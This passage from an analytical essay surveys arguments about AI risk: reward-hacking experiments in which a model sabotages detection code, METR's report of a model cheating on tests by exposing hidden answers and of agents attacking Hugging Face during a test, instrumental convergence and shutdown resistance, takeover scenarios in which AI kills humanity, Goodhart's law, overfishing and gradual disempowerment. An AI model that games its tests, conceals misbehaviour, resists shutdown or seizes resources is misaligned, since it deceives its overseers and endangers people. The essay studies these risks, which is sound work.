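A later experiment used training closer to what companies do. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. When they told it during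 training that cheating was acceptable on these tests, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it could act on its own.

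## Whether an indifferent system would harm people

Suppose that training does produce a capable system that gives people no weight. People might still be safe from it. A chess program gives its opponent's welfare no weight either, and losing to one costs nothing but pride. Indifference leads to harm only in combination with other facts about the system and its surroundings, so the argument has four premises:

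1. The system gives people's welfare no weight when it selects an action.
2. Its goal can use more resources than it already has.
3. People depend on some of those resources, or control them.
4. The system is able to take them, and doing so costs it less than it gains.

A system that meets all four conditions, and reliably does whatever serves its goal best, will take the resources and leave people without them. The program that chooses sites for dams meets them on a small scale if a government builds wherever it recommends. The Slammer worm met them without any planning, because its copies filled networks that people were using. Few would deny that indifferent technologies can do damage of this size, but people disagree about whether the same reasoning extends to a system far more capable than humans, and to everything people need to live.

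### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a system could take resources even if acquiring them is not part of its goal. He imagined a robot built only to play chess. It cannot win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. He argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

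Yudkowsky applied this idea to people in the same year, writing that an AI need neither love you nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The atoms in human bodies are by themselves a weak reason to fear for one's life, since they make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. The argument is more convincing if it also covers the land, water and sunlight that people need to survive.

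Bostrom generalized these observations into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012. He concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue means such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, thinking better and acquiring resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. If so, people could predict, without knowing a system's final goal, that it would try to acquire things they need.

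Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applied the thesis to a superintelligence that cares nothing for any living thing. Such a system could use the energy in living matter. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields roughly ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Because the biosphere can be burned only once, sunlight would supply far more energy over time, but the system could use both. It would burn the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it required, and if it also surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them.

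Not every goal can use unlimited resources, however. AlphaGo often won by tiny margins because its training rewarded winning regardless of the score, so taking more of the board gained it nothing once victory was nearly certain. A system told to fetch one cup of coffee might likewise stop after delivering it. Yudkowsky replies that a system can nearly always do slightly better by spending a little more energy, and that the easiest course for a system that avoids effort might be to build one that doesn't. He also expects companies to keep replacing less persistent systems with more persistent ones, because customers want machines that can cure cancer. But a persistent system can still stop when its task is done, so the premise that a goal can use more resources is more likely to hold for open-ended goals, such as making money, than for errands.

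### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot can shut down, go through a left door to a room with one place to stop, or go through a right door to a room with two.

```
start ─┬─ shut down ─── off
       ├─ left door ─── A
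       └─ right door ─┬─ B
                      └─ C
```

The robot's goal is a ranking of the four places where it could end up. Leaving out ties, there are 24 possible rankings. "Off" comes first in six of them, A in six, and B or C in twelve. A robot with a randomly chosen ranking will therefore go right, to B or C, half the time and avoid shutdown three-quarters of the time. It usually avoids shutdown because "off" is only one of the four outcomes, not because anything in its design makes it dislike being off. With 99 places beyond the doors, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

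Turner and colleagues defined the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that positions offering more possible futures have at least as much power under most goals. To decide what holds for "most" goals, they took any assignment of rewards to outcomes and counted how often the result held when those rewards were shuffled among the outcomes. They also proved that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best action. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Of these claims, the conjecture matters most to the argument from indifference.

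Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting goals in this way. He imagines replacing the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. If that is a sound prediction, designers can make a robot safe by offering it Dreamland. If a clever robot would realise that all those states are much the same, the number of states is no longer a basis for predicting what it will do, and the prediction about shutdown is unsupported too.

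A defender could answer that the differences between a running machine's possible actions matter for most goals, while the choice of which sheep to count does not. That seems right, but it relies on some knowledge of what the machine's goal is likely to be about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling goals reveals little about how an actual agent acquired its goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those outcomes would make him rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. Adding those options does not make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. The language models retrained on insecure code support his point, since their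 values did not change at random either.

### How much power an indifferent system would seek

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposed, as Thorstad does not, that an agent's desires are random, and asked what the agent would tend to do. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. A preference for keeping options open need not be bad for people, because an agent that disempowered humanity would have fewer others to deal with and might lose options as a result. Gallow also warned against making the thesis true by definition, for example by defining "power" as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, which any agent could use.

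Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He imagines an agent that maximises its expected utility but whose utilities are random, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one path offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the path widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept some risk to do so. Survival usually counts as a gain in power on this measure, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

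Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, and which path gives more power then depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, with one-sixth for each of the rest. An agent for whom three outcomes are perfect and one is worthless does better on the first path, where it is certain to get a good outcome, than on the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants only one of the four does better on the second path, where its chance is one half instead of one third. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what a random agent will prefer.

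The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would let the agent get whatever it wants, so it might take large risks to gain it. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about systems with a real chance of such power than about systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things. His result also depends on the agent having no aversion to seeking power as such. One agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

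Thorstad thinks a case for catastrophe needs much more than this. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even if power is useful to most agents, they may not pursue it, and those that do may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad uses the term "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents probably would go that far, and he argues that none of the leading defences establishes it. Turner's theorems, for example, at most suggest that a machine that already aimed to disempower people would resist shutdown.

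Thorstad is also unpersuaded by stories about badly specified goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, it refused and explained that its aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. This reply shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act, because good behaviour in conversation did not carry over to every task in Anthropic's experiment with cheatable tests.

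Much of Thorstad's case is about whether future systems will be indifferent, and less of it is about what an indifferent system would do. If he cared nothing for other people or for fairness, only the risk of getting caught would stop him from robbing a bank. An indifferent system would likewise be restrained only by that risk, and near-absolute power would remove it. But his demand for an argument about degree still needs an answer. A system could seek a good deal of power without wanting the particular things that people need, so it matters how much it would gain by taking those things.

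### What it would cost to spare the Earth

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued against the view, held by some optimists, that a superintelligence would not bother with the Earth because it is such a small part of the solar system. Suppose the system builds a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all of its light. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap that lets through about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight, or less than a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but its small size alone does not give him a reason to hand it over.

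The figure comes from comparing two areas. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r, about 6,400 kilometres, on an imaginary sphere whose radius d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The disc covers πr² out of 4πd², which is r²/4d². But collectors closer to the Sun orbit it faster than the Earth, so a hole in one part of the swarm would soon point the wrong way. Either each collector must turn aside as it passes between the Sun and the Earth, or the swarm must always let light through a strip along the Earth's whole orbit. The strip is 2r wide and 2πd long, so it covers r/d of the sphere. This is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 100,000 times the fraction covered by the disc.

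A small preference for human survival could outweigh either loss. If the system values our survival at some fraction of the value it places on the Sun's entire output, it will leave the gap as long as that fraction is larger than the share of sunlight it gives up.

| Gap in the swarm | Share of sunlight lost | Same share of $170 billion | Smallest preference that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
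| Open along the whole orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | about $7 million | 1 part in 23,000 |

If a system's preference for sparing Earth is exactly zero, it will not do so, however little it would have to give up, unless it would have to give up nothing. Yudkowsky makes this point, and it is hard to fault as a claim about complete indifference. The comparison with Arnault is less apt for a system with some small concern for people. Giving $77 to everyone in the world would cost Arnault over $600 billion, more than he has, while there is only one Earth to spare. People would also be asking to keep something they already have, and many who would refuse to give a stranger money would still hesitate to take the same amount from him.

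People might instead offer to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently. Some critics infer that a superintelligence would do better to trade with people than to rob them. Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's result assumes both parties continue to exist. The result does not show that the work people could do with a given amount of sunlight would be worth more to the system than the sunlight itself. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and their numbers fell steeply.

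Trade is more likely to protect people when taking their property by force is difficult or risky. People routinely do business with others who are far richer, and small countries trade with far stronger ones, partly because fighting and breaking the law can hurt even the stronger side. A system that faced rivals, police and courts might respect people's property for the same reason, even if it cared nothing for them. This protection weakens as taking things becomes easier and safer, so it is least reliable against the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

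### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged Soares in the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that by killing everyone an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever have. Even a tiny preference for people to be alive or dead would outweigh that gain. Human societies spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year) on many things, including protecting animals and showing respect for gods that most of the spenders do not believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI trained by people, and dealing with them daily, would care about them less than that.

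If the Sun were all the system had, one trillionth of its energy would be about 450 times too little for the moving gap that preserves Earth's sunlight, and over 40 million times too little for the permanent one. But Christiano was counting everything the system might eventually reach. If the system set aside a trillionth of all its energy for people, that would be enough for the moving gap once it controlled about 450 stars like the Sun, and for the permanent gap once it controlled around 40 million. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, although most are dimmer than the Sun.

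The online comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* questions this calculation's assumption that the system would give people a fixed share of what it has. Suppose the system values human survival as much as the output of one large power station. The sunlight that falls on the Earth equals the output of more than 100 million such stations, so the system would take the sunlight. Acquiring a billion more stars would not change that choice if it valued each additional watt as much as the last. Greater resources would help people only if the system valued additional energy less as it gained more, or if it set aside a fixed share of its resources, as people do when they give a tenth of their income to a church. A reply to the comment accepts that the amount to be gained could outweigh a small preference for preserving the Earth, but would not describe such a preference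 as a willingness to give up a billionth of the system's resources.

Soares objected that Christiano had changed the subject, since Soares's essay was about an utterly indifferent system. He thought Christiano had in effect granted that such a system would kill people. He also considers slight concern of the right kind almost as hard to instil as full alignment, meaning getting a system to want what people want it to want. He did think it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But people who save a wilderness often reshape it to suit their own taste, and such an AI might similarly replace humanity with an improved imitation.

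The discussion of another of his essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, includes a story about this, in which members of a weaker species are waiting for humans to arrive. One hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by murder and seem to care slightly about being nice, will leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have firm opinions about how the species ought to live. Human history has examples of both, and a missionary who wants to help can be harder to live beside than an indifferent trader.

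Both sides accept that a superintelligence with no concern for people, and with the power to do as it liked, would probably destroy what people need. They disagree about how likely it is that a system would have no concern at all, or would care about the wrong thing. The answer depends on what training puts into a system and on whether competition would later erode any slight concern it had.

### Side effects, conflict and deliberate killing

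*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes between a superintelligence killing people unintentionally, killing them because it is fighting someone else, and killing them because it wants them dead. If AIs with effectively all power cared nothing for people, and nobody else gave them a reason to keep people alive, the paper predicts that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The swarm around the Sun would kill people by blocking sunlight, but ordinary factories could kill them sooner by heating the planet, since all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. If machines on the Earth gave off a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, its surface would warm by about six or seven degrees Celsius, and the machines' heat output could keep growing. Christiano thought that ruining the climate in this way was more likely and more important than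 blocking the Sun.

He guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay a system's expansion by about a month. The Sun has about five billion years left, and a month is one part in 60 billion of that, so slight concern for people could be enough to make a patient system accept the delay. The delay would matter much more to a system that cared only about the near future. For one that looked only ten years ahead, a month would be almost 1% of that time. Such a system would have less reason to build an empire, but more reason to cut corners in anything it built.

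Conflict can give even a patient system a reason to hurry. If two AIs are competing for control, a lead of a few days could decide which of them gets most of the resources, so either would risk losing if it slowed down to spare people in its way. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI only slightly stronger than people might also kill many of them while taking over, by carrying out threats or because it had no gentler way to make itself safe. Caring slightly about people would do little to stop an AI from harming them in these conflicts, because it could lose a large part of everything it could have. Soares doubted that such fights would last long, since he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead.

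An AI could also have reason to kill people deliberately without hating them. Soares argued that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a system could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using at most a tiny fraction of its resources. If he is right, a secure superintelligence with even slight concern for people could spare the resources to let them live, but one with no concern would still save those resources by killing them. A weaker system might be unable to provide the guards. An AI might also have goals that are incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre, or it might dislike people.

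Christiano thought all of these were more likely than death through pure indifference. He estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Another participant first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20%. These are personal guesses about systems that nobody has built. Even if people survived a takeover, they could lose control of their future.

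## What optimisation does to whatever the goal leaves out

A process can harm people by failing to take them into account, even when everyone taking part cares about them. In the 2000s, the government required English hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. The clock started when a patient came through the door, so some hospitals left patients waiting outside in ambulances. The staff still cared about their patients, but they were working towards a target that didn't count the time in the ambulance.

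This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the British economy tended to break down once the government relied on them to control it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four causes of the gap between a measure and the goal behind it in 2018, which exam marks can illustrate. The pupil with the highest mark was probably lucky as well as able, so a school that picks pupils by their marks will slightly overestimate their ability. Marks may reflect understanding among pupils who study a normal amount, but not among those who only practise old papers. A teacher who raises marks by setting easier questions does not improve pupils' understanding. And pupils who know that only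 marks count may cheat. Luck usually does little harm, but cheating gets worse as pupils get cleverer, so it is the most worrying cause for advanced AI.

### When an incomplete goal must end badly

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, and plenty of targets do more good than harm. But in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal is certain to end badly. To illustrate, suppose a town has ten units of money and spends *a* on roads and *b* on clinics. The true value to its people is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either does less good than the one before. The town starts with two units in roads, five in clinics and three unspent. It then hires a manager and pays her according to how much she puts into roads.

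| Roads (a) | Clinics (b) | Manager's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The manager begins by spending the idle money, and everyone gains. After that, she can build more roads only by closing clinics. Her score rises at every step, so it doesn't show when she starts doing harm. Comparing the town with how it was before she arrived would not help much either, because people remain better off than before until she has put about 9.7 units into roads. Moving the last unit reduces value by 0.84, more than moving the previous four combined.

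The loss is limited here because the square-root formula puts only a finite penalty on having no clinics. With natural logarithms instead, the value would be 2.30 at the start, 3.22 at the best point and 2.20 with one unit left for clinics. It would then fall without limit as clinic funding approached zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers losses of this unlimited kind. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but a robot's goal counts only J of them, where J < L. A state of the world s is possible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room to increase the others. People's utility U also rises with every attribute. The robot keeps changing the world until it has satisfied its own goal as fully as possible.

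If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at the lowest level it can reach. The main theorem shows that, for any level of utility u, however bad, the robot will eventually push people down to u or below if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Second, some missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result does not depend on which attributes the goal leaves out or how the robot searches.

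Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a hypothetical website that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, which all compete for limited attention and space. When the researchers gave the site any two of these as its goal, total value always ended lower than it began.

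The theorem assumes that C rises with every attribute, so giving up some of one thing always makes room for more of another. But real goods often depend on each other. If the road builders need clinics to stay healthy, even a manager who cares only about roads will keep some clinics open. Such dependence can protect people from a process that gives them no weight, for as long as the process depends on them.

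A goal can also go badly wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage, which is useful only for getting to its real goal. Suppose the real goal is worth 100, but after reaching it the agent must wait about a thousand steps before it can try again, so it earns about 0.1 per step. If its designers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate stage at 5 per step, the agent earns more by staying there for ever. People make a similar mistake when they keep postponing the retirement they are saving for.

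Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute the goal doesn't mention, which works in the model but is hard in practice, since the designers may not know what they left out. The other is to keep changing the goal so that it always counts whatever people currently care about most. The town's roads-only goal works well until the fifth unit, when roads and clinics become equally worth improving, and the town should then change the goal or tell the manager to stop. The proof that this works assumes that the robot wastes nothing it takes, doesn't resist correction, and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the manager moves one unit a day, a council that meets daily can stop her at the best point, but one that meets weekly will find only one unit left for clinics, and one that meets monthly will find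 none.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier papers on limiting how hard a system optimises an imperfect goal. A manager allowed to move only three units would have done only good. But somebody has to know where to set the limit, and they could not work that out from her score.

### The northern cod

The fleets that fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador pursued a large catch each year. Their goal left out the fish that had to stay in the sea to breed, and they kept fishing until most of those fish were gone.

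People had fished there for centuries without doing lasting damage. Hakai Magazine describes a model, based on catch records going back to 1508, in which the cod population stays relatively stable until the 1960s. For most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, boats took between 100,000 and 200,000 tonnes a year. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* describes how fleets acquired better nets, sonar, and factory trawlers after the Second World War. The trawlers could freeze their catch and stay at sea for months. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and was down to 139,000 tonnes ten years later.

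In 1992 the Canadian government closed the cod fishery, intending to reopen it after two years, but did not formally end the closure until 2024. Cod had supported around 35,000 fishers and plant workers, according to *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015). *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries* cites fisheries department figures showing that the total weight of the stock recovered from 9,800 tonnes in 1995 to 481,300 tonnes by 2016. Other cod stocks have also been slow to recover. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, which covers 19 collapsed stocks, notes that most recovery measures have not worked well, perhaps because several pressures on the fish reinforce one another.

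The catch at first resembled the town manager's score, since it kept rising while the stock shrank. It then fell, because next year's catch depends on the fish left this year. Anyone trying to catch as much cod as possible over fifty years would therefore have left far more in the sea. The mistake of counting only the present year is common. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* finds that fleets have often responded to a shrinking stock by fishing harder, until almost nothing was left to catch. It also mentions an early history of American whaling that gave "the whales have become shy" as the reason for falling catches.

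The collapse required trawlers, since boats with hooks and small nets could hardly have taken 810,000 tonnes in a year. But governments chose how much the trawlers could catch, at least after 1977, when Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles. Before then foreign fleets had done most of the damage, taking about 80% of the 1968 catch according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. Canada could now have protected the remaining cod, but it built up its own offshore fleet instead. Around 1990 the quota was still close to 200,000 tonnes, as much as boats had taken in a good year when the stock was many times larger. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) blames politics. Probe International is a campaigning group, but a comparison with Norway supports its conclusion. Cod in the Barents Sea also declined in the late 1980s, but Norway and the Soviet Union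 cut their quotas sharply and that stock recovered, although the boats were just as modern.

Poor data is a partial excuse. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* includes an assessment from shortly before the collapse, which estimated that the stock had shrunk by around 10% in 1989 and 1990. It still forecast further growth if boats kept taking about 200,000 tonnes a year, because many young fish seemed to be on the way. Such errors happen partly because managers often judge a stock by how much boats catch for a given amount of effort. When cod become scarce, the survivors gather in the best places and trawlers use sonar to find them, so the technology that helps deplete the stock also keeps catch rates high. *Local overfishing may be avoided by examining parameters of a spatio-temporal model* describes this happening on the Scotian Shelf, further south, where catch rates from places with plentiful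 fish hid the decline until it was too late.

Cold water also contributed to the collapse, according to *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*, but only after decades of overfishing. Government policy seems mostly to blame for the final collapse, because inshore fishers had complained of shrinking catches through the 1980s, and a cautious government could have acted on their complaints without waiting for better surveys. The government put off strong measures out of concern for the jobs of people in Newfoundland, but the delay destroyed far more of those jobs.

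### AI models and their tests

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a model may find ways to pass that its developers did not intend. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

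METR could score these attempts in three ways, with very different results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks do not reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom rows shows how far a score can move away from what it is supposed to measure. A customer who checked only whether a program passed its tests would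 see a result closer to the bottom row.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored. The cause of such behaviour is harder to identify. Anthropic's experiment with cheatable programming tests found that training can teach a model to cheat, but that does not establish the cause in any other case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after serious incidents, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

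METR is somewhat reassured that it saw GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried by a later model that hardly ever misbehaved. Developers can remove only the misbehaviour they detect, so repeated rounds of correction may favour models that hide it, and a lack of detected cheating would then be a poor measure of honesty. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so could teach the model to leave its intentions out. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

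### Selection without a planner

Natural selection can produce ruthless behaviour without anyone setting a target. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness is readier to mate when she has no young cubs. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A lion that spared all cubs would leave fewer descendants, so a gene for sparing them would die out. This happens regardless of the harm to the cubs, and the lion need not understand it.

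Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses this example to argue that competition could do the same to AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI development plausibly meets all three, since companies produce many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever sells. Web browsers have already changed in this way, as when Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

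Hendrycks thinks that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the precautions people would otherwise take. He also thinks that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents never to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents may seldom break the law, but they will do better when a profitable crime is unlikely to be discovered. Other companies will then copy the second company or lose business.

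The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes such changes without mentioning genes. If copies are faithful, the average level of a trait changes in each round of copying by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves and w̄ is the average number of copies. Suppose that 1% of AI agents are willing to break the law, and that companies copy those agents 5% more often in each round. The ratio of lawbreakers to the rest then grows by 5% a round, and after 94 rounds they make up half of all agents.

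| Advantage in each round | Rounds to go from 1% to half | At one round every three months | At one round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 24 years | 4 days |
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 19 days |
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 1,150 years | 6 months |

Hendrycks emphasises that evolution depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. He suggests that AIs could eventually modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, in which case evolution would be over before people had noticed it. But a modification adds to selection only if something tests the new version against its rivals. Selection for speed and efficiency could be very fast, because a program can try out a faster way of sorting a list in a second. Selection for commercial ruthlessness might be much slower, because finding out which of two agents runs a more profitable business may take months, however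 quickly the agents think.

The size of the advantage is also unknown. Hendrycks gives reasons to think that less scrupulous agents would do better, but he does not measure how much better, and the table shows that a small change in the advantage can make a large difference to the outcome. There may be no advantage if customers avoid agents that could get them taken to court.

### Losing influence by degrees

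Unlike the clinics in the town, people have so far been protected because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Both therefore have reason to keep people alive and reasonably content, even when their leaders care only for money or power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this protection without any sudden seizure of control. If machines do the work, companies need employees less. If machines also produce most books, films and conversation, culture no longer has to suit the people who used to produce it. A state that can tax automated companies and run itself with AI has less need to listen to its citizens. A loss in one area makes the others harder to defend, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect the money they still have.

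*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the logic of the incomplete goal to whole societies. Companies pursue profit and states pursue strength, and these goals have often served people well because achieving them took human work. On this view, people wrongly believed that growth was good for them in itself, when it was good for them because they helped produce it, which was a temporary feature of the economy.

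*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that losing wages is different from losing control. People will still own companies, and when machines do all the work, the income will go to the owners. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than half. Machines may make most of the films, but people with money will still choose which ones to watch. The essay says it is particularly hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, so they could reach agreements, and if their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted, those systems would warn them of what was coming.

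The essay concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI systems that do not do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. That is a good reply to the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares. If income goes to the owners of capital, a person who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs depends on the owners' generosity or on the government. Most of humanity could then be disregarded even if the machines did exactly what their owners asked.

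Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* also doubt that honest advice would be enough. People want several things at once, and some of what they want now conflicts with what they will want later. An AI that does as its user asks may help him avoid an unpleasant subject, and he may end up worse off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the strongest version of this argument. In that version, some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and anyone who holds back loses ground. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds this more convincing than expected, but still guesses that everybody losing power to well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AI.

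Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It assumes that people would lose their jobs, culture and votes without organising to resist, which would be very unusual in history. People also respond to what they expect to happen, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, and thinks this conflict could stop or reverse the trend.

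He is surely right that people would resist, but they would need some way to make their resistance effective. Strikes work because employers need workers, and AI might remove that need. People would still have votes, courts and property, which would be most effective if used early. Newfoundland's inshore fishers also objected to what was happening to them, but the fishery collapsed even though they lived in a democracy and were right about the fish.

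### Whether people can steer the selection

People, rather than nature, choose today's AI models, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and farmers have turned wolves into sheepdogs. If customers want helpful and honest AI, selection could make AI more helpful and honest with each generation. This is a serious objection to the comparison with lions, because a lion gains nothing by pleasing a human, while an AI model that displeases its users may have no successors.

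Breeders get the traits they select for, but they often get others too. Farmers bred chickens to grow quickly, and many of those chickens can barely walk. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, and customers cannot always tell the difference. The argument from breeding is therefore strongest for qualities that buyers can check and that affect the buyers themselves, such as whether a program runs. It is weaker for honesty in a system that is good at concealment. It is weaker still for harm to other people, because the buyer may benefit from that harm, as a landlord may from software that raises his tenants' rents.

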